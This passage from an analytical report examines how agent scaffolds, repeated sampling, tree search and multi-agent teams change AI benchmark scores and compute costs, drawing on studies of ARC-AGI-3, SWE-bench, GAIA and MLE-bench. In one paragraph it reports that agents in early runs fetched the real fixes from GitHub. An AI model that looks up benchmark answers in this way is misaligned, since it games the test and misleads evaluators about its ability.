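The Decoder reports that ARC Prize defended its standard scaffold by arguing that a shared setup, without settings specific to one company, keeps comparisons fair. ARC Prize later began publishing two scores, one from the standard scaffold, which lets a model carry forward the notes it writes, and one from an adapted scaffold, which uses the developer's own memory features. For OpenAI's models, those features are retained reasoning and compaction.

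The gap between the two scaffolds remained large as the models improved. On 17 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6.2 Astra got that score with the adapted scaffold, and Faisal gives 70.3% for the same model with the standard one. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with the adapted scaffold and 49.8% with the standard one.

ARC Prize's breakdown for the earlier GPT-6 Astra includes the cost of each run at six settings for how much the model reasons before acting. The games come from an unpublished set.

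| Reasoning setting | Score, standard scaffold | Score, adapted scaffold | Cost, standard scaffold | Cost, adapted scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

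The adapted scaffold scored higher and cost less at every setting. Better memory saved computation because the model did not have to repeat its earlier reasoning. Across the 167 combinations of game and setting that both scaffolds solved, the adapted one used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times faster. The adaptation made the system far more capable while reducing its inference compute, so a token limit would have constrained the weaker version first.

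The bottom row suggests that retained reasoning is only part of the explanation. With the reasoning setting at "none", the model should have little private reasoning to retain, yet the adapted scaffold still raised the score by more than 61 points. Compaction, or some other difference in how the two scaffolds handle the record, probably accounts for much of that gain.

It is debatable whether the adapted scaffold adds capability or the standard one removes it. OpenAI trains its models with retained reasoning and compaction and uses both in its products, so the standard scaffold takes away something the models learned to rely on. The standard score is reasonable for comparing different companies' models under equal conditions, but the adapted score is more relevant for estimating what people can do with a deployed system, because the adapted scaffold is closer to what customers use.

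Confusing the two scores exaggerates progress. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that a widely shared comparison set GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, from the adapted scaffold, against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, from the standard one. In the standard scaffold, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement between models released about two months apart, but a substantial part of the headline difference came from the scaffold.

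### Replacing the whole scaffold

Most developers choose a complete scaffold rather than adjusting one part at a time, and scores vary widely between scaffolds. Guo and colleagues report that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored between 23.2% and 38.8% on SWE-bench, depending on the scaffold. Giving the agent more freedom did not always help in that period. Wang and Huang cite Agentless, a deliberately narrow scaffold that outperformed freer agents on software tasks.

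The largest differences appear with small models. Wang and Huang compared Mingbird with three other open-source scaffolds, Goose, OpenCode and agent-mini, using four open models of 2 to 35 billion parameters and 18 tasks that each required producing a usable file. Over the 288 runs, Mingbird averaged 0.886 and the others 0.631, 0.479 and 0.405. With the smallest model, gemma4:e2b, Mingbird scored 0.821 and the best of the others 0.271.

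Runs in the other scaffolds failed mostly because the model gave up or never started. In one scaffold, the model made no tool calls in 21 of 72 runs. With the smallest model, 53 of the 54 runs in the other scaffolds ended within two minutes, although the time limit was at least 90 minutes. A larger model will usually notice that it has not produced the file and continue, but a small one needs software to do the checking. Mingbird compensates for this with completion checks, a repetition detector and careful use of the context window.

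Wang and Huang wrote the tasks and also built Mingbird, which they designed for small models on Windows computers. The other scaffolds are designed for large cloud models and Unix-style command lines. Part of the gap therefore reflects how well each scaffold suits the test. However, Mingbird also came first or tied for first in all three parts of τ²-bench, an independent benchmark in which agents deal with simulated customers.

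With more capable models, a similar choice had much less effect on success. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, ICML 2026) tested Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in Goose, OpenCode and a third scaffold, OpenHands-SDK. On 50 command-line tasks, each model's pass rates differed between scaffolds by 0 to 8 percentage points, or at most four tasks. Only the largest gap was clearly distinguishable from chance. All three scaffolds could run commands and return the results, and these models could apparently do most of the rest themselves.

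The number of tokens per solved task, however, differed by up to a factor of 40. For the same model, inference compute could differ by as much, before allowing for text the provider has already processed and stored. An outsider who saw only the token counts would learn little about how many tasks each agent could solve. Each scaffold also had a typical way of failing, which was the same with both models. Goose's failures were mostly reasoning errors. OpenHands-SDK more often failed to verify its work or ran out of turns, and OpenCode tended to sit in idle loops until time ran out.

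## Repeated sampling, search and teams of agents

The agents described so far attempt a task once, in a single sequence of steps. A scaffold can also call the model many times on the same task, to collect several attempts and choose among them or to divide the work among several agents. These methods can raise scores a great deal, but most also multiply inference compute. A higher score may therefore come from how the scaffold organises the calls or simply from the larger number of calls.

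### At least one success in k attempts

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 299 |
| 10% | 65.1% | over 99.9% | 29 |
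| 30% | 97.2% | over 99.9% | 9 |

The formula describes a single problem. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that it gives only an upper bound when applied to an average score over a whole benchmark. For example, a model might average 10% because it solves half of the problems 20% of the time and never solves the other half. Ten attempts per problem would then solve 45% of the benchmark, compared with the formula's 65%, and no number of attempts would solve more than 50%. Failures in such a case are correlated, because one failure makes it more likely that the problem is one the model cannot solve. In the logs that Bay and Yearick analysed, repeated attempts at the same problem were close to independent, and the correlation came almost entirely from differences in difficulty between problems.

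### Picking the right attempt

A user usually needs one answer, and a correct attempt is of little use if nobody can tell it from the wrong ones. The simplest way to choose is by vote, taking the most common answer. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and no wrong answer more than 10% of the time, more attempts make the vote more reliable. If it still gives the right answer 30% of the time but gives one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, ten attempts have a 97% chance of including the right answer, but the vote tends to pick the wrong one, and more attempts make that more likely. Bay and Yearick find that the result of a vote usually stops changing within a few dozen attempts.

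A system that produces a correct answer in one of its attempts may still fail to choose it. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), increasing the number of attempts from 8 to 16 raised the share of hard problems with at least one correct attempt from 60.3% to 68.9%. The accuracy of the final answer, chosen with help from a trained verifier, went from 37.9% to 38.0%.

A checker that tests each answer directly does better than a vote, because it can pick out a correct answer that appeared only once. Programmers can run code against tests, and a proof assistant can check a formal proof line by line. Most checkers make mistakes, however. Suppose the scaffold submits the first attempt that passes, and the checker accepts every right answer but also accepts a wrong one with probability f. The share of submissions that are right is

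p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

With p at 10% and f at 5%, this comes to 69%. With p at 1% and the same checker, it is 17%, because wrong answers so outnumber right ones that most accepted answers are wrong. More attempts don't change either figure. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Stroebl and colleagues, who found this ceiling with software tests and concluded that the best number of attempts is often small. The 1 − (1 − p)^k curve is therefore a fair guide to capability only where checking is nearly perfect or a wrong try does no harm.

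### Search with backtracking

When attempts are independent, one that goes wrong at its last step counts as a failure, and the next starts from scratch without reusing the steps that were right. In tree search, the scaffold prompts the model for several possible next steps, scores each partial solution, continues from the most promising one and returns to an earlier point when a branch scores poorly.

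How much this saves depends on how well the scaffold can score unfinished work. Suppose a solution has five steps, and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. A single run succeeds with probability 0.6^5, or 7.8%. Three full runs with a perfect check at the end take 15 steps and succeed 22% of the time. If the scaffold instead spends the 15 steps on three candidates at each stage, and can always recognise a correct step, each stage succeeds with probability 1 − 0.4^3, or 93.6%, and the whole solution succeeds 72% of the time. If the model has to score every candidate itself, the compute needed roughly doubles. Six full runs would use about as much compute and succeed 38% of the time, which is still less often than the search.

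That advantage disappears if the scores are no better than guesses, because the search is then as likely to abandon good branches as bad ones. Backtracking also requires steps that can be undone, so a scaffold can restore an earlier copy of a sandbox but can't take back a sent email.

### Debates and divided roles

In a team, the model calls read one another's output. The simplest version is a debate, in which several copies of a model answer the same question, read the other answers and revise their own. Its cost rises faster than the number of agents, because each has to read what the others wrote. For K agents and T rounds, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, puts the token bill, measured in single answers, at

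K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

where r is the share of a single call's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. With five agents, two rounds and r at one half, a debate costs as much as 20 separate answers.

Reading each other's answers can make agents less accurate as a group. Choi and colleagues (2025), whose results Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalyses, compared debates with votes on 14 pairings of model and benchmark. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time. A vote over five agents' opening answers, taken before any of them had read the others, was right 74.7% of the time, but after the agents debated, accuracy was only 71.5%.

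Discussion can lower a group's accuracy if enough of its answers are already right. Suppose a round of debate corrects 20% of the wrong answers and spoils 10% of the right ones. A group that starts at 50% accuracy gains 10 percentage points and loses 5, while one that starts at 75% gains 5 and loses 7.5. The break-even point is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1), or about 67%, and a group that starts above it does better to vote without debating.

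Other teams divide the work. A planner breaks the task into parts, workers carry them out with tools, and a reviewer accepts the result or sends it back. Every role can be the same model with different instructions. Each role has its own context window, so the team can handle more material than one window would hold. The reviewer is also less biased towards the answer than a model that has spent 50 steps producing it. The drawback is that a worker has only the information in the planner's message.

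### Three scaffolds on GAIA

Jason Starace's *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* compares a team of this kind with two simpler designs. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace registered the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. He then ran five models in three scaffolds on 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions, with three attempts at each. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished.

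The baseline was ReAct, the reason-act-observe loop. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, a planner writes a short list of next steps, an actor executes them with tools, and a rater either accepts the answer or asks for more work. The planner-then-executor scaffold writes one plan without tools and hands it to a fresh call that carries it out. These are the scores on Level 2, leaving out runs that hit a software fault:

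| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 75% | 86% | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 6 |

On Level 1 the gaps ranged from 3 points for Opus to 25 for Haiku. Starace had predicted that the team would beat ReAct only on Level 2. The team clearly beat ReAct on Level 2 with the three Claude models, but the differences for Gemini and GPT-5.5 could be due to chance. A prediction that planning first would help most with attached files was wrong. Agents in the two structured scaffolds made fewer tool calls on Level 2 (about 9 and 6 per run, against 22 for ReAct), and more of their runs that hit a tool error still ended in a correct answer.

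The 28-point gap probably overstates what the structure contributed, because any comparison with ReAct mixes the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools. ReAct had a web browser that agents operate page by page, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Opus's scores on those two scaffolds, which had identical tools, differed by one point.

Technical failures add to the doubt. In 314 runs, all with Claude models and the two structured scaffolds, the agent stopped after Anthropic's interface returned an error code that Anthropic's own software library did not recognise. If those runs count as wrong answers, the gap for Opus shrinks from 28 points to 14. Excluding them also introduces bias, because the error tended to occur after the scaffold had trimmed older material from the record, which happens in long runs and so perhaps on harder questions. Starace also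 switched off the models' reasoning mode to save money, and a written plan may add less when the model already plans during its reasoning.

The comparison between the two scaffolds with the same tools is cleaner, and its result depended on the model. Haiku scored 26 points higher with the team, while Gemini scored 11 points higher with the single plan. Gemini also processed fewer new tokens per run with the single plan, about 57,000 compared with 86,000 for the team.

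Total token counts don't always show such differences. Opus used about 314,000 tokens per Level 2 run both in ReAct and in the team. In ReAct, only about 20,000 of these were new, and the rest were stored text that the provider had already processed. The team's separate roles could reuse less, so about 71,000 were new, which raised the total bill for the Level 2 runs from $82 to $155.

### Teams and single agents on equal budgets

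Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a simple rule for interpreting such comparisons. If a team loses to a single agent that used no more compute, coordination did not help. If the team wins, the gain can be attributed to coordination only if the single agent had at least as much compute available. Many published gains fail this test. In an audit of nine studies, teams beat one direct answer in 123 cases, but 53 of those wins became ties or losses when the teams were compared with repeated sampling instead.

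The broadest experiment is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design, with the same tools and prompts throughout. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team: independent agents whose outputs the scaffold only joins together, a centralised team under an orchestrator, a decentralised team whose members debate, and a hybrid of the last two. The average effect of using a team was close to zero (−0.3%), but the effect varied greatly between tasks.

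On financial analysis, the centralised team raised the success rate from a single agent's 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. One agent could read regulatory news while another went through company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. On PlanCraft, a planning test set in the game Minecraft, every team did worse than a single agent, and using independent agents cut the success rate from 56.8% to 17.0%. Crafting an item takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item, whereas a team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Teams improved results on web research by at most 9.2%, and all four did slightly to moderately worse than a single agent on SWE-bench Verified.

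The budgets were only roughly equal. Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of iterations, but the centralised team averaged 27.7 turns and the single agent 7.2. By the rule above, the losses on PlanCraft are strong evidence against coordination, while the gain in finance may partly reflect the team doing more work.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled the budget more tightly. They gave single agents and five team designs the same number of reasoning tokens on questions that combine several facts. The single agent came first, or statistically level with the first, at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which is too little for useful reasoning. Their explanation is that a message M between agents is computed from the context C that a single agent would have in full. Information theory then guarantees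 that M cannot tell more about the correct answer Y than C does:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

The inequality describes an ideal reader, but a real model can overlook a fact in a long or cluttered context. A team whose members each read a short part may then recover more. Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up with a single agent in those conditions, which include reading separate documents in parallel, as in the finance test.

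Conversation with a customer is harder to divide among agents. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, ran a pre-registered test on the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench. Their team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, a database agent and a policy adviser. Even when allowed up to four times as many tokens as a fairly long single-agent conversation used, the team scored 28 points lower on average than a single agent. With no token limit, it at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens. Yang and Shi report that their design had a flaw. The orchestrator never saw the definitions of the database tools, and when it told the database agent to change records, the agent followed the order exactly only about a quarter of the time. Sharing those definitions across the team might narrow the gap.

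There is little evidence from the newest models. In *Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol planned eight power systems both as a single agent and as a team. The costs were identical for five systems and slightly higher with the team for the other three. A single agent can also provide some of the benefits of a team. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that an agent with a library of written skills came close to team performance with far fewer tokens, until the library held too many similar skills.

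### What the compute buys

The table applies these methods to the example model with 100 billion active parameters. A short question takes 10,000 tokens, and an agent's task takes a million. The figures for teams assume that tokens rise in proportion to the turns or overhead that Kim and colleagues measured.

| Method | Compute (FLOP) | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer to a short question | 2 × 10^15 | 4 seconds |
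| Vote over 5 answers | 1 × 10^16 | 20 seconds |
| Tree search, 3 scored candidates at each of 5 steps | 1.2 × 10^16 | 24 seconds |
| Debate, 5 agents and 2 rounds | 4 × 10^16 | 80 seconds |
| 100 answers, each scored by a model of equal size | 4 × 10^17 | 13 minutes |
| One agent's task | 2 × 10^17 | 7 minutes |
| The same task, centralised team | 7.7 × 10^17 | 26 minutes |
| The same task, hybrid team | 1.2 × 10^18 | 41 minutes |
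| The same task, 10 independent attempts | 2 × 10^18 | 67 minutes |

Gains from repeated attempts come almost entirely from using more inference compute. Ten attempts use ten times as much compute as one, unless a reliable checker lets the scaffold stop early, and each further attempt usually adds less than the one before. Most of the gain from debate also comes from repeated attempts, since a vote over the same opening answers does as well or better with less compute.

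Organisation helps when it stops the model from wasting work. A good checker picks out usable answers from attempts the model would have made anyway, and search drops a bad branch before the model spends compute on the rest of it. A plan that suits the model can both raise the score and lower the cost, as it did for Gemini on GAIA. Dividing a task helps when its parts are separate and too large for one context window, but hurts when each step depends on the previous one.

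Teams can also finish sooner than a single agent because their members work in parallel, but this speedup has a limit. In the web-development tasks of *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), the number of tokens used per agent fell until the team had about eight members and then rose again, while the total number of tokens kept growing.

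## Whether scaffolds add less as models improve

If scaffolds added less to better models, limits on training compute would become more reliable, because a model's training would determine most of what any system built on it could do. Some engineers think this is already happening. In *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, McAteer (2026) argues that models keep learning in training to do what the scaffold did for them, and that engineers keep deleting the parts of the scaffold that are no longer needed.

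The evidence supports the claim that scaffolds add less as models improve only for elaborate scaffolds on familiar coding tasks. There, they now add little to what a strong model can do with a simple loop and a command line. They can still add a lot on newer and longer tasks. Hardly any studies test how strong models would do without the loop and the command line.

### Commercial scaffolds against simpler ones

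Anthropic and OpenAI have put a lot of work into Claude Code and Codex, the scaffolds they sell to programmers. In February 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, checked whether these products outperform the general-purpose scaffolds it uses in its own measurements. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in the basic ReAct loop, and GPT-5 in Codex and in a METR scaffold called Triframe.

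METR tested whether the differences could be due to chance by using bootstrap samples, which redraw the results at random and recalculate the time horizons each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in about half of the samples (50.7%), and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. The second result suggests Triframe may do better than Codex, but neither difference was statistically significant.

Only the comparison with Claude Code tests an elaborate scaffold against a simple one. Codex is a simple loop with a better file editor and longer instructions, while Triframe makes several model calls before every action to give advice, propose actions and rate the proposals. The GPT-5 result is therefore no evidence that a simple loop is enough.

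METR also checked whether Claude Code had run short of tokens, but raising its budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the estimate. A harder problem is that people mostly use these products interactively, while METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help, even though there was no user to reply. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the improvement programmers noticed between April and December 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex rather than from better models. METR's tests cannot settle that, because without a user they miss any gain from a scaffold that makes an agent easier to steer.

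A non-significant difference can also mean that the test was too small to detect a real one. Liu and Han (2026) addressed this in *What Does a Harness Buy?* by rerunning the same model in the same scaffold to measure how much results change by chance. They tested seven models on SWE-bench Verified in two full-featured scaffolds, Claude Code and OpenCode, and in the minimal mini-SWE-agent. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold typically altered the outcome of 13% of tasks, as did a rerun, while changing the model altered 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 percentage points across four models (90% confidence interval −0.9 to +1.2).

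The four models included Claude Opus 5.5 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model. The Qwen model solved about 70% of the tasks and did no better in Claude Code than in mini-SWE-agent. If elaborate scaffolds mattered less only because models had become very capable, this small model should still have benefited from Claude Code. A more likely explanation is that recent models of all sizes have been trained heavily on this kind of task.

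Individual pairings of model and scaffold could still differ a lot. OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two scaffolds with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it did not let the model continue when a reply reached the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks. Liu and Han also cut the agents off from the internet, because in early runs 71% of attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the real fix from GitHub. A comparison that allows web access may partly measure how easily each scaffold lets the model look up the answer.

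Two studies outside SWE-bench also found small average differences between scaffolds. *ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) ran 12 models in five scaffolds on everyday computer tasks, and the scaffolds' overall scores ranged only from 42.9% to 45.2%. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) used private tasks that the models could not have seen in training. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% of them in Anthropic's own scaffold and 50.0% in a neutral one. This small average difference may hide large effects in opposite directions, since Anthropic's scaffold was 9 points behind on tasks in software repositories and almost 24 points ahead on programming-contest problems. However, Arjmandi split the tasks this way after seeing the results, and only 19 were contest problems, so the pattern needs to be confirmed.

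### Falling gains on SWE-bench

None of these studies follows one scaffold across successive models. *Beyond the Model* does this with published scores from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, where some scaffolds appear with more than one Claude model. The table gives each scaffold's lead over mini-SWE-agent with the same model. The last column converts the lead into log-odds because scores flatten near 100%.

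| Scaffold | Model | Score in mini-SWE-agent | Lead (points) | Lead (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 9.6 | 0.39 |
| SWE-agent | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 4.1 | 0.18 |
| OpenHands | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 13.6 | 0.57 |
| OpenHands | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 5.5 | 0.25 |
| Listed as "Tools" | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 10.4 | 0.43 |
| Listed as "Tools" | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 7.5 | 0.35 |
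| Listed as "Tools" | Claude 4 Opus | 67.6% | 5.6 | 0.27 |

All three leads shrank, and they shrank in log-odds too, so the benchmark's ceiling does not explain the decline. Chance might explain some of it. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which ten identical runs on this benchmark differed by up to 6 points, with a standard deviation above 1.5. Each change in a lead is calculated from four scores, so if each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the change has a standard deviation of about 3. SWE-agent's drop of 5.5 points could then be noise, but OpenHands's drop of 8.1 is harder to attribute to chance. The table also covers only two generations of models, both from 2025.

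With later models, the ceiling matters much more. Guo and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.7 at 82.0% in mini-SWE-agent, and Claude Opus 5 has since reached 97%, which leaves at most three points for a better scaffold to add. Near the ceiling, a scaffold will seem to help less even if its effect on the log-odds of solving a task stays constant. If a scaffold always added 0.8 to the log-odds, a model that solves 5% of the tasks in a minimal scaffold would solve 10.5%, one that solves 50% would solve 69%, and one that solves 95% would solve 97.7%. Those are gains of 5.5, 19 and 2.7 points.

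The UK's AISI tracked SWE-bench results over a longer period. At each date, it compared the strongest model in a simple ReAct agent with the strongest model in the best scaffold built outside the institute. The gap peaked in late 2024, when the best scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, the newest model in the simple agent did not match the previous generation's best agent. The gap had begun to narrow in AISI's most recent tests, which covered models released up to October 2025. AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less effective, scores were nearing the benchmark's maximum, or scaffold developers had not yet caught up with the newest models.

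AISI's method always picks the best of many outside scaffolds, so it measures what the most successful developer achieved, while Liu and Han's measures what a user gets from an ordinary product. AISI's method is more informative for a regulator worried about the most capable system someone could build, though some of the winning scaffolds may have been tuned to the benchmark.

Another approach is to keep the model fixed and vary the scaffold. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) tests one Qwen model in 35 successive releases of the scaffold Qwen Code. Liu and Han report that the releases brought no significant gain in score and nearly doubled token use. But with only 50 tasks and two runs per release, the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of a few points.

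### Elaborate scaffolds for machine-learning work

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) provides the best evidence that strong models do not need elaborate scaffolds. Its main benchmark, MLE-bench, consists of past machine-learning competitions, in which agents earn medals by matching the scores of the best human entrants. Scaffolds for this work have grown to include search trees over candidate programs and teams of specialised agents. Brilliantov and colleagues added such features one at a time, keeping the model, hardware and time limit the same.

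Giving the model direct access to files and a command line had by far the largest effect. After that, no addition significantly improved results, and some made them worse. On a set of 14 tasks, one long session with GLM 5.2, a strong open model, won medals in 55.7% of runs. When the scaffold encouraged the model to delegate work to subagents, the rate was 45.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. With three parallel sessions that sent one another messages, the rate fell to 33.3%.

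With GLM 5.2, the single session also did better than the four published scaffolds that Brilliantov and colleagues tested, winning medals in 62.5% of runs on the full set of tasks, compared with 47.1% for the best of the four. With Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, a published scaffold called MLEvolve had the higher average, although the confidence intervals for the medal rates overlapped. This fits the idea that elaborate scaffolds make up for what weaker models lack.

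The study's minimal agent still gets some help. The software tells it to continue whenever it stops early, and it has tools for submitting results, running jobs in the background and checking the hardware and remaining time. Removing its ability to check hardware and time lowered its performance. The study also gave each setup the same time and hardware, but not the same number of tokens. With GLM 5.2, the single session used about $12 of model calls per run, while one of the published scaffolds used about $2. In the parallel runs, all three sessions shared one graphics processor. The experiment therefore cannot show what an elaborate scaffold could do with a much larger budget, where teams and repeated attempts would probably help most.

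### Tests in which newer models gained more

On some benchmarks, the gap between scaffolds has widened with newer models. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code and data. The team that runs the Holistic Agent Leaderboard had tested models on it in CORE-Agent, a standard scaffold the team had built itself. Then the researcher Nicholas Carlini tried Claude Code. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports these scores:

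| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | almost 10 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Claude Code's lead grew from 14 to 18 points between the two Sonnet models. Between the two Opus models, Claude Code went from trailing by almost 10 points to leading by 36. Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code rose to 95% after the team corrected grading errors, but this isn't comparable with the 42%, which uses the original grading.

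Opus 4.5 scored lower in CORE-Agent than the older Opus 4.1 did, so at least part of the 36 points probably arose because CORE-Agent limited the new model. The team suggests that detailed instructions that helped earlier models may hinder later ones, or that Anthropic tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code. The result shows that testing a model in a single scaffold can badly underestimate its ability. The team did not test Opus 4.5 in a plain loop, so the result is little guide to how it would have done there.

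*Beyond the Model* found that the direction of the trend depends on the task. It compared OpenCode with mini-SWE-agent across five Qwen and five DeepSeek models. On SWE-bench Pro, which also consists of bug reports and similar requests, OpenCode's lead fell from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. With the DeepSeek models, OpenCode barely helped the weakest, helped the middle ones more and made almost no difference to the strongest, which scored 34.3% in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent.

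ProgramBench is harder, because the agent has to write a whole program from scratch, often tens of thousands of lines long. Only the newest models consistently did better on it in OpenCode. Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9 in mini-SWE-agent, 51.7 in OpenCode and 52.3 in Claude Code, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained a similar amount. GitTaskBench, a set of open-ended tasks that use existing software repositories, showed the same pattern. As models improve, a scaffold's gain on a given task may rise before it falls, because a weak model cannot use a complicated scaffold and a strong one does not need it for an easy task. The peak would then come later on harder tasks. The study ran every model with its reasoning mode switched off, which may have left more for the scaffold to contribute.

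The study also added individual features to mini-SWE-agent on ProgramBench. Subagents designed for the task, for instance to compare the new program's behaviour with the original's, raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 5.9 points. General-purpose subagents lowered the score. Compressing the record of earlier work also lowered it, by 4.9 points for the same model. Studies that compare "elaborate" with "simple" scaffolds may disagree partly because they add different features.

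Scaffolds fitted to one model and task can still produce large gains. *Self-Harness* (2026) describes a method that automatically improves a scaffold without changing the model, tools or budget. The improved scaffold raised the open model GLM-5's score from 44.4% to 85.0% on AppWorld's tasks in simulated apps. The method improved the score in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, including on tasks it had not used to revise the scaffold. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), by contrast, scaffolds written by strong AI models helped GPT-5.4-mini much more than they helped a stronger Gemini model. The Gemini model already scored close to the maximum, and the scaffolds' extra rules sometimes disrupted answers it would otherwise have got right.

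Other controlled results also conflict with the idea that scaffolds generally add less as models improve. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* did not find that stronger models are generally less sensitive to the scaffold. On ARC Prize's puzzle games, better memory raised the best score of GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models available at the time, by 37 points.

### Models that suit particular scaffolds

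Developers increasingly train models inside the scaffolds they sell, which can make the gap between a model's scores in different scaffolds large or small regardless of how capable the model is. The blog post *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) examines coding tests in which the software company Ramp ran each model in its developer's scaffold and in a generic one with only a command line. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.4% in its developer's scaffold and 73.0% in the generic one, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 3.4 points higher in the generic one. GPT-6.1 Terra and the weaker GPT-6 Luna each scored 9.8 points lower in the generic scaffold.

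The post concludes that the smartest models lose little, but two of its own results fit that conclusion poorly. Muse Wonder and GPT-6.1 Terra score 41 and 42 on a general capability index, yet Muse Wonder lost only 0.8 points in the generic scaffold, less than GPT-6.1 Terra did. Capability cannot explain that difference, but training might. The post also picks out the three largest and three smallest losses, which makes any pattern look stronger than it would across all the models.

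Liu and Han cite a more direct test, in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when moved to another. Untuned models varied far less. A large gap between scaffolds can therefore reflect training that made a model worse in unfamiliar scaffolds, as well as the quality of the familiar one. The same issue affects METR's comparison, which used GPT-5 in Codex rather than GPT-5-Codex, which METR thinks may be much better at using that scaffold.

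### A simple scaffold compared with none

Nearly all the scaffolds in these studies already let the model act, read the result and try again. Their differences measure what further features add to that, which is only part of a scaffold's total contribution:

total gain = (elaborate scaffold − simple scaffold) + (simple scaffold − no scaffold)

In the SWE-agent tests, GPT-4 Turbo gained substantially from both parts, with seven points from the specially designed commands and about eight from the ordinary command line. For Claude Opus 5 on SWE-bench Verified, the first term in the formula can be at most three points. The second term is unknown because the 97% score does not measure how many tasks the model would solve in a single answer without running code.

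Brilliantov and colleagues come closest to measuring the second term on recent models. They compared agents that could use files and a command line with models that could only write a complete program as text. GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, the strongest models they tested, improved a great deal with direct access, and weaker models such as Gemma 4 also improved. The final releases of DeepSeek V4 gained more than the preview versions, which Brilliantov and colleagues take as a sign that fluency with tools matters more than size. The comparison probably understates what a scaffold adds to a bare model, because software ran the text-only models' programs and sent back the error messages.

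Better models may therefore gain more from a simple scaffold and have less need for an elaborate one. This would make testing easier, because an evaluator using a loop and a command line would come closer to measuring a model's full ability on familiar tasks. It would do less to make compute limits reliable. A simple scaffold adds nothing to training compute, so the gain that persists is also the hardest for a limit on training compute to bound. Such a limit would also tend to leave weaker models in use, and in several of these studies elaborate scaffolds helped those models most.

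## Moving capability between a model's weights and its scaffold

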